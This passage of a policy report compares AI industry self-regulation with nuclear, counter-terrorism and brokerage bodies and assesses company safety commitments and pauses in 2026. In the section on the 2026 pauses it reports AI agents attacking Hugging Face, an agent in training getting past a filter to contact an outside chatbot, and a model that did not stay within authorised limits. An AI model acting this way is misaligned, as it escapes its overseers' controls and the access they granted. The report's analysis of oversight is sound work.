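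Rees and the National Commission treat Peach Bottom as the moment the industry learned to take INPO seriously, and they are probably right. But Philadelphia Electric's leaders did not act on private criticism from experts until the regulator had closed the plant and replacement electricity was costing the company about $5 million a month.

Nuclear safety improved over the following decades. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every nuclear utility belonged to it, so researchers lack the comparison group of non-members that they had for chemicals. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that both INPO and the NRC inspected some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry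 funds it. INPO gives its grades only to the industry, so the public can't judge its rigour or impartiality.

### Online platforms: the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The closest precedent for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos in December 2016 and founded GIFCT in June 2017. At the time, European politicians were threatening to fine platforms that left such material online.

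The database holds hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from an image or video. When a member removes a beheading video, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members can then find copies by comparing that hash with the hashes of their users' uploads, so members don't have to send one another the video. Some kinds of hash still match after small changes, such as a new file format, but heavier editing can prevent a match. Each company applies its own rules about what to remove, so a match doesn't oblige a member to do anything.

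In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked about 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 were posted before it removed them. Users kept editing the video, and the companies shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions. The companies would have done much worse without hashes, but even close cooperation could not stop the video from spreading.

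Under pressure after Christchurch, the companies announced in September 2019 that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit. In 2020 it appointed Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, as its first executive director. It also set up an advisory committee of government officials and people from civil society, but the companies kept control of the operating board. GIFCT has much the same structure as the Frontier Model Forum, except that it did form the advisory body it had promised.

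Critics mainly complain that outsiders can't inspect the database. If a platform deletes a Syrian activist's footage of an air strike, the activist may never learn whether a shared hash was the reason or which company supplied it. One company's mistake can also spread to the others. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in 2020 that such arrangements could become "content cartels", in which platforms make decisions about speech together and none is accountable for the result.

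The critics also objected to the database's scope. GIFCT originally relied on a United Nations sanctions list made up largely of Islamist groups, so the database excluded much far-right material. GIFCT widened the scope after Christchurch, and again in 2021 to cover material such as attackers' manifestos.

GIFCT publishes the size of its hash database and the kinds of material in it, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum has done for its own exchange. These counts don't show how many of the hashes are mistaken or how many matches each member ignores. GIFCT sets conditions for joining, such as a public ban on terrorist content, but it doesn't inspect how well members enforce their bans. Nobody knows how much terrorist material goes undetected, so GIFCT's overall effect is unknown. Since June 2022, European Union law has also required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour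 of an official order.

### Four conditions

King later listed three features of effective programmes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The Frontier Model Forum already has the third. The table splits the other two into inspection, sanctions and a regulator in reserve, and adds shared fate, meaning that one member's failure hurts all the others.

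| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | GIFCT | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members graded themselves | Expert teams visited every two years | None | None |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Loss of membership at most | No published penalty or procedure for expulsion |
| Shared fate | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate, and growing since the 2026 incidents |
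| Regulator in reserve | For the law, but not for the codes | Could close a plant | Weak at first, stronger since 2022 | The EU and some states; no US federal agency that licenses models |

The chemical industry shows that a shared fate isn't enough to make self-regulation work. After the Bhopal disaster, every chemical company had a reason to want the industry's reputation to improve, but each could benefit from that improvement while leaving the expensive work to others. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of the industry instead of what the industry does. Fishermen who overfish don't have that option, because changing public opinion doesn't restore the fish.

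The Forum's members also depend on one another's conduct to some extent. After the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, for example, Australia planned a law for frontier developers generally. But an AI company can win customers from a rival's mistakes. Nuclear utilities faced much less competition, so they had less to lose by helping one another.

The electricity industry provides the best evidence for the theory that self-regulation needs a credible threat behind it. Utilities improved their nuclear plants under INPO inspections backed by the NRC. They managed toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, after political opposition had blocked regulation and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Coal ash and reactors differ in many ways, but the National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement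 government oversight but can't replace it.

INPO had all four conditions at once, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most, or whether three would have been enough. The certification studies at least suggest that an inspection achieves little if the inspector checks only procedures.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The National Commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because their technology varied more, they guarded it more closely, and they worried about antitrust claims. Frontier AI companies have the same problems.

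Frontier AI developers also lack a settled measure of safety. A chemical plant can track its emissions, and a nuclear plant can count emergency shutdowns and record its workers' radiation exposure. These measures are imperfect, but they let inspectors tell when one plant is doing worse than another. An AI developer that reports no incidents, by contrast, may have a safe model or poor monitoring. A model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still answer one after a jailbreak. If AI executives met privately to hear their companies' safety grades, they would probably dispute how the inspectors had worked them out.

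INPO's inspectors also had decades of experience with reactors that changed slowly. AI companies release major models several times a year, so an inspection every two years would miss most of them. Inspectors would also need to examine unreleased models, since OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved one.

Some of INPO's methods would still work for AI. Inspectors could check whether a company protects its model weights, investigates near misses and lets its safety staff delay a launch, all without giving the model a single score. Companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford an inspectorate as large as INPO's. The threat of closure behind INPO's inspections would be harder to copy. The NRC could shut down a nuclear plant, as it did with Peach Bottom for two years, but even a regulator with the same legal power over AI could not recall a model once its weights were public.

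## Whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments

No organization inspects AI companies the way INPO inspects nuclear plants, so outsiders have to judge whether the companies kept their promises mostly from what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for all 16 signatories: the seven companies that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

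### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company earned a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

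The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent).

Anthropic's result on model weight security shows how the scoring worked. The commitment has three indicators.

| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in a secure environment | Anthropic described controls meant specifically to protect its weights, such as requiring two people to approve an action | 1 |
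| Has a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic's safety framework mentioned one | 1 |
| Limits access to weights to staff who need it | The framework discussed tools for managing access, but did not specifically mention weights | 0 |

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67 percent. It may well have restricted access to its weights all along, but it had not clearly said so. A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its promise but said nothing could also score zero.

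Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments on either of the two figures Wang and colleagues give, 17 percent and 23 percent. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the companies with no points but gives it full marks in the table of scores. Companies have a good reason to withhold some details of their defences, since these could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

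Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 percent) and on red-teaming (35 percent). Their best result, 92 percent for marking AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because the researchers gave full credit to companies whose models produce neither. As a result, four of Anthropic's 24 points came from a promise that did not apply to it.

Companies averaged 64 percent on public reporting, and only Anthropic earned all seven points. OpenAI missed two points, one for reporting its main model's limitations and one for reporting its appropriate uses. Because the companies had promised to publish this information, the missed points look more like broken promises than the zeros on security do, although the researchers still had to judge how much detail was enough.

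The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each scored 67 percent, while the highest-scoring non-member, IBM, scored 53 percent.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because the main one was to publish a safety framework. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations made this commitment. They included all six of the Forum's present members. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government announced that the companies had also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

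METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, included at least ten of the original 16 signatories by March 2025. They included the Forum's six members, Cohere, the Emirati company G42, the South Korean company Naver, and xAI. Every Forum member had therefore published a framework soon after the deadline, but as many as six of the ten other signatories had not.

Some signatories still hadn't published a framework more than a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recorded that Z.ai, which had signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, had no published framework. It also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Z.ai's breach is among the clearest in this field, and the company faced no consequences for it.

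A company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework even if that framework left every decision to its chief executive. The Index's reviewers found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become fuller, but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the agreement of senior executives. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

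### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has issued the Index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents and survey answers from nine companies, up to 3 June, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table combines the Institute's summary with the previous edition, its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The "existential safety" area covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

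| Company | Forum member | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | No | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
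| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | No | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* also carries a February 2026 announcement of a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades help such a campaign. The Institute leaves the grading to the panel, which includes respected researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. But one panellist runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

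Each panellist chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed on Anthropic's C+ or split between As and Ds. Small changes in grade probably mean little. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C, for example, reflects a fall of only 0.03 points.

The Index's panel grades companies against its own idea of good practice, not their promises, which is the bigger problem for judging whether they kept their word. DeepSeek can fail without breaking a promise because it signed neither the White House commitments nor the original Seoul list. The Index's finding about promises that companies had changed is more useful here.

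### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

If a company changes its policy before doing something the old version forbade, it does not breach the policy, and a study that checks conduct against current policies will find no breach.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

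Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This fits its wider case for building frontier models. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on who builds AI and the choices they make.

The Index's reviewers called the weakening of pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse it. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy of racing to build advanced AI responsibly also induces others to race, and that the company's standards are still far too low.

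Anthropic's argument has some merit, because if it is a month ahead of a rival with weaker safeguards, a pause may delay a dangerous model by only a month. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety, and that is when the new exception applies. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. The company knew it had competitors when it made the original pledge, so customers, staff and legislators who relied on that pledge have reason to trust its next one less.

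Anthropic's old pledge may still partly apply, because changing its own policy does not change what it promised at Seoul. If it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate, and justified this by pointing to a competitor, it would be following version 3.0 of its policy but apparently breaking the Seoul commitment. The other three companies could end up in the same position.

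Version 3.0 does make some later changes easier to follow. It relies on a roadmap of dated safety goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old text of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company declared the goal complete on 6 October. Readers can compare the result with the original wording, which is impossible when a company silently replaces a document, but they still have to trust Anthropic's judgement that it succeeded.

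Laws such as California's penalise a developer for not following its own framework. They may lead companies to revise their frameworks more often, because a company that doubts it can keep a promise now has a legal reason to weaken it beforehand.

### The pauses of 2026

Russell said in the July Index that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so," but OpenAI withheld one from release within the next three months.

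In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

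On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and uses that involved tools, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

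OpenAI shelved a finished model after an unwelcome test result, an expensive step that the White House commitments had failed to require. But it soon released another model. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI lost one release and perhaps two months. The length of the delay matters less than whether the newer model stays within its limits more reliably.

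Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November it announced that it had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

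Amodei called the resulting delays "costly", and six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent, which is around $100 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. So Anthropic may have lost time but improved its reputation and share price, and it could have been aware of those benefits even if its concern about safety was sincere.

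These cases show that companies sometimes hold back when nobody can force them to. They also weaken the argument for version 3.0, because Anthropic delayed its next model alone, nine months after deciding it should not be bound to pause while rivals were close behind. But a six-week delay is much easier to accept than an open-ended one, and the old pledge would have kept Anthropic waiting until its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic says it may extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied in January, but it isn't obliged to.

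### Six tests of legitimate authority

A company that kept every promise would still be deciding for itself how much risk to impose on other people. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks whether arrangements like this meet political theorists' standards for legitimate authority. Rost applies six tests to the companies' commitments and to five other arrangements, including the regulation of AI medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

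| Test | Question | Company commitments | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the public get reasons for decisions that it could reasonably accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must the decision-maker disclose, explain and face consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Adequate |
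| Subsidiarity | Are decisions made at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Does the arrangement still work if one part fails? | Failing | Strained |

Almost no voluntary promise can pass the legitimacy test. Under Rost's criteria, an arrangement fails if it exercises something like government authority without democratic authorisation. A bakery's promise to keep nuts out of its bread also lacks democratic authorisation, but that doesn't make it a worse promise. The test is fair only if the companies or their supporters offer the commitments as a substitute for law. If the commitments are a precursor to law, they need to be useful, and the legislature can provide the legitimacy later.

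Accountability is a fairer test, because the companies made their commitments publicly and invited people to rely on them. Rost is slightly too harsh in concluding that none of the three parts of accountability works. Wang and colleagues found enough published information to award 53 percent of the available points. California can also fine a large developer for not following its own framework, though Rost discusses the law only as a duty to report incidents. "Strained" would be a reasonable rating for companies under that law.

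Rost is too generous to the companies' commitments on corrigibility. Rost rates them "strained" because companies can correct their own models, but rates the UK AI Security Institute "failing" because it can't compel companies to do so. No outside body can stop a model under either arrangement, which should count as failing under Rost's written criteria. Rost acknowledges that another reviewer could reasonably give the commitments a lower rating.

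Rost alone designed this framework, chose the cases and gave all the ratings, and asks for other raters to check them. The commitments also cover the most capable AI systems in the sample, so Rost can't separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing such systems. The comparison with the FDA is still useful, because the FDA can recall a device without its manufacturer's consent and a company's promise can't give anyone else that power.

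### How much credit the Forum deserves

The strongest evidence in the Forum's favour is that its members scored 34 percentage points higher than other signatories. Part of this gap came automatically with membership, because Wang and colleagues gave members points on two indicators for sharing non-public safety information through the Forum. But the members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the study's cut-off, and the earlier briefings the Forum has described covered published findings. Without those two indicators, the gap is still about 30 points.

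Most of the rest of the gap probably reflects which companies join the Forum. It admits large frontier developers that have already shown a commitment to safety. Many of the other signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell business software and have less reason to publish tests for biological weapons. The Forum's guidance also can't have caused much of the gap, because its main technical reports on safety frameworks came out after the study's cut-off.

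The Index similarly scored all four Forum members it covers (it omits Amazon and Microsoft) higher than all five non-members in July 2026. But in December 2025, Meta scored below the non-members xAI and Z.ai despite having been a member for a year and a half. New laws explain Meta's later improvement just as well as membership does, since the reviewers noted that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

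Membership in the Frontier Model Forum did not stop companies from weakening their promises. All four companies that the reviewers criticised for retreating from pause pledges belong to the Forum, and its published rules gave it no reason to object. The accounts of the 2026 pauses describe no role for the Forum, and Rost does not assess it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing successive versions of each company's framework. If members adopted a recommendation soon after the Forum published it, and similar companies outside the Forum did not, that would be good evidence that the Forum contributed to the change. The comparison would also show whether members had ignored its advice or had already been following it before the Forum published it.

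## Industry bodies with power to audit and sanction

The Forum could not have stopped four of its members from weakening their pledges to pause, because the companies never gave it that power. An industry body needs inspectors who can demand records and question staff to find out whether a member has kept a promise, and it needs penalties to deter members from breaking one. A company facing a penalty may resign, so either the law must require it to stay or it must lose something valuable by leaving. Nuclear utilities that left INPO, for example, would have risked losing their insurance. Somebody outside the industry also has to supervise the inspectors, because they may be lenient with the industry that pays them.

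These powers work badly on their own. If membership is optional, penalties drive out the companies most likely to incur them. If membership is compulsory but nobody supervises the body, a few large competitors can decide who else may do business. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' regulator that AI companies have taken as their model, has all four.

### How FINRA works

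FINRA is a private non-profit, but its authority comes from a statute. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, and police their own members. Joining was optional, but brokers had a commercial reason to do so, because an association could forbid its members to give trade discounts to non-members. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for most firms that deal with the public. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

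A new brokerage deals with FINRA in roughly this order:

1. The firm registers with the SEC and applies to FINRA, which looks at its business plan, its capital and the people who will run it. Its brokers must pass exams before they can sell securities.
2. The firm follows FINRA's rules on matters such as advertising and recommending investments. FINRA drafts these rules and files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most can't take effect until the SEC approves them.
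3. FINRA's examiners inspect the firm at least once every four years, and more often if they consider it risky. They can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses.
4. If FINRA finds a breach and the firm doesn't settle, a panel hears the case. It can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it.
5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

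Expulsion is a serious threat because the firm can't carry on selling to the public as a non-member. The SEC also inspects FINRA itself.

In the mid-2020s FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It had roughly 4,000 staff and took in more than $1 billion a year, over 300 times the Forum's revenue. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, its largest penalty until then. It fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million in March 2025. Fines of that size would have little effect on an AI company worth over $1 trillion, so a similar body for AI would need the power to impose much larger fines or suspend a model.

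Some critics think FINRA is too gentle with brokers. In 2009 a committee of its board found that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. The staff had hesitated partly because they weren't sure the certificates of deposit he sold counted as securities. An AI body could hesitate in the same way over a dangerous model that fell just outside its definition of a frontier model.

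Other critics think a private body shouldn't have this much power over anyone's livelihood. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, went to court when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held, at a preliminary stage, that the Constitution probably bars FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision.

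The Alpine decision limits the kind of industry body AI companies could set up, even with Congress's help. A statute could give the body power to shut a developer out of the market, but a government agency would probably have to review the decision before it took effect. A purely private association could expel members without that review, but an expelled company could keep selling its models.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. FINRA's defenders could mostly agree, since the SEC oversees nearly everything FINRA does.

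### Hassabis's proposal and the federal plan that stalled

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA. He wanted the United States to lead it and preferred it to a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he thought it could be a public–private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

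Six days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models with industry help. That week, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA, and warned that its success would depend on design choices people were making at the time.

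Officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, more specifically attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House reportedly then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

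Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on the body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were modelling it on the regulator that oversees American brokers. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

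The companies therefore kept the comparison with FINRA after losing the parts of FINRA that only a government can supply.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, to sell securities to the public | No law requires it; membership rules undecided | No |
| Who inspects members? | FINRA's examiners | Undecided; outside auditors may do some of it | Nobody |
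| What are the penalties? | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None announced | None published |
| What does the government do? | Approves rules, hears appeals, inspects FINRA | Nothing formal | Nothing formal |

### What SAFA would do

Nearly everything public about SAFA's design comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, and the companies could have changed their plans since. The sources said SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for outside auditors, and turn the companies' existing promises into specific standards.

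The last of these could make the companies' vague thresholds precise. SAFA could define "significant" help to an attacker as, say, halving the time a novice needs, and an auditor could then check whether a company had kept its promise. The companies would first have to agree on the number, which the Forum's members haven't managed to do.

The auditor qualifications could give SAFA real influence without any new federal law. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Many bills in Congress would also require audits. If SAFA issued the only recognised qualification, the companies facing the audits would have helped decide who could carry them out. Legislators could prevent this by having a public body license the auditors, as the draft Great American AI Act would have done.

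Whether SAFA would test models itself was still undecided in September. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but members of SAFA's working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Some wanted to add tests to CAISI's. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work, or whether SAFA would repeat some of it.

There is a good case for having one body set standards and another do the testing. A body that designs a test, runs it and certifies the result has no reason to look for flaws in its own test. But if SAFA does no testing, it will depend on a few outside groups to do it, and some of those groups depend on the companies for access to models.

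The possible leaders of SAFA come from a small circle. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He is a former White House adviser on AI and, before that, was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other names included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. For scientific adviser, the working group discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises CAISI. 李 cautions that nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR would presumably want SAFA to recognise it as an evaluator, and Christiano would have ties to a regulated company, its private regulator and the government's testers at the same time.

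### Meta and developers of open-weight models

Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to face SAFA's first round of evaluations. SAFA would set the capability threshold that determined which models needed evaluation, and it could later apply its standards to these developers' models.

But SAFA couldn't make Meta take part. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products. If Meta released a model that crossed SAFA's threshold, SAFA could publish an unfavourable report, and customers or insurers might respond, but SAFA couldn't order a test, obtain the model before release or stop the launch.

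Excluding open-weight models would leave a large gap, because a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Including them is also risky, because the three founders mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers and compete with companies that give models away. For example, a safety standard that required developers to monitor every user would be easy for OpenAI to meet but impossible for the developer of an open-weight model. That standard might be justified for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for a small model that helps an accountant sort invoices. The company supplying the accountant's model would also have no say in the standard.

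David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar objection to the law Amodei proposed in November. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, he calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. A high enough threshold would answer most of this objection, since few small companies train models near the frontier. But the founders would choose SAFA's threshold, and they have an interest in where it falls.

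By early December the companies had apparently not announced that SAFA had opened, chosen a leader or adopted any rules, though they still had time to meet their own target.

### Testing by agreement with the government

For now, CAISI's testing is the closest thing to official inspection of frontier models in the United States. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, examine their models before release. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Companies Commit to Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations Through CAISI Partnership* reports that other large developers have since accepted similar testing.

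A company that submits a model to CAISI gets a second opinion from people with no product to sell, some of whom may have access to secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. The company also takes a small risk, because ignoring a bad result would be embarrassing. But CAISI tests only what the company agrees to show it, and it can't delay a release, even if its testers want more time.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and Arvind Raman was reported to be his replacement (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief after Chris Fall resigns*). People in the industry complain that CAISI lacks money and technical expertise. They may be right, but the companies that say so are also planning a body that could take over part of its work. Congress could fix both shortages with a larger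 budget.

The administration has stronger tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government can therefore stop a model, but it has no published test for deciding when to do so, and companies can't prepare for rules that officials make up during negotiations. FINRA's members, by contrast, know which rules they have to follow and where to appeal.

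### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 took the opposite approach and relied on the companies' goodwill. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is 308 words long, by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). It asks each company to do four things:

- run internal controls that monitor its models in training and in use
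- set up an internal team to oversee those controls
- have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work
- give a committee of its board the job of receiving both sets of findings

This arrangement is sensible, and banks and other large companies have long used something like it for their accounts. Its weakness is that the company has the final say on whatever the checks find. If an auditor found that OpenAI's controls would not detect an agent breaking out of a test, the auditor would tell a committee of OpenAI's board, which could order a repair or decide that the risk is tolerable. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government, the public or the other signatories.

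Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026) and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other.

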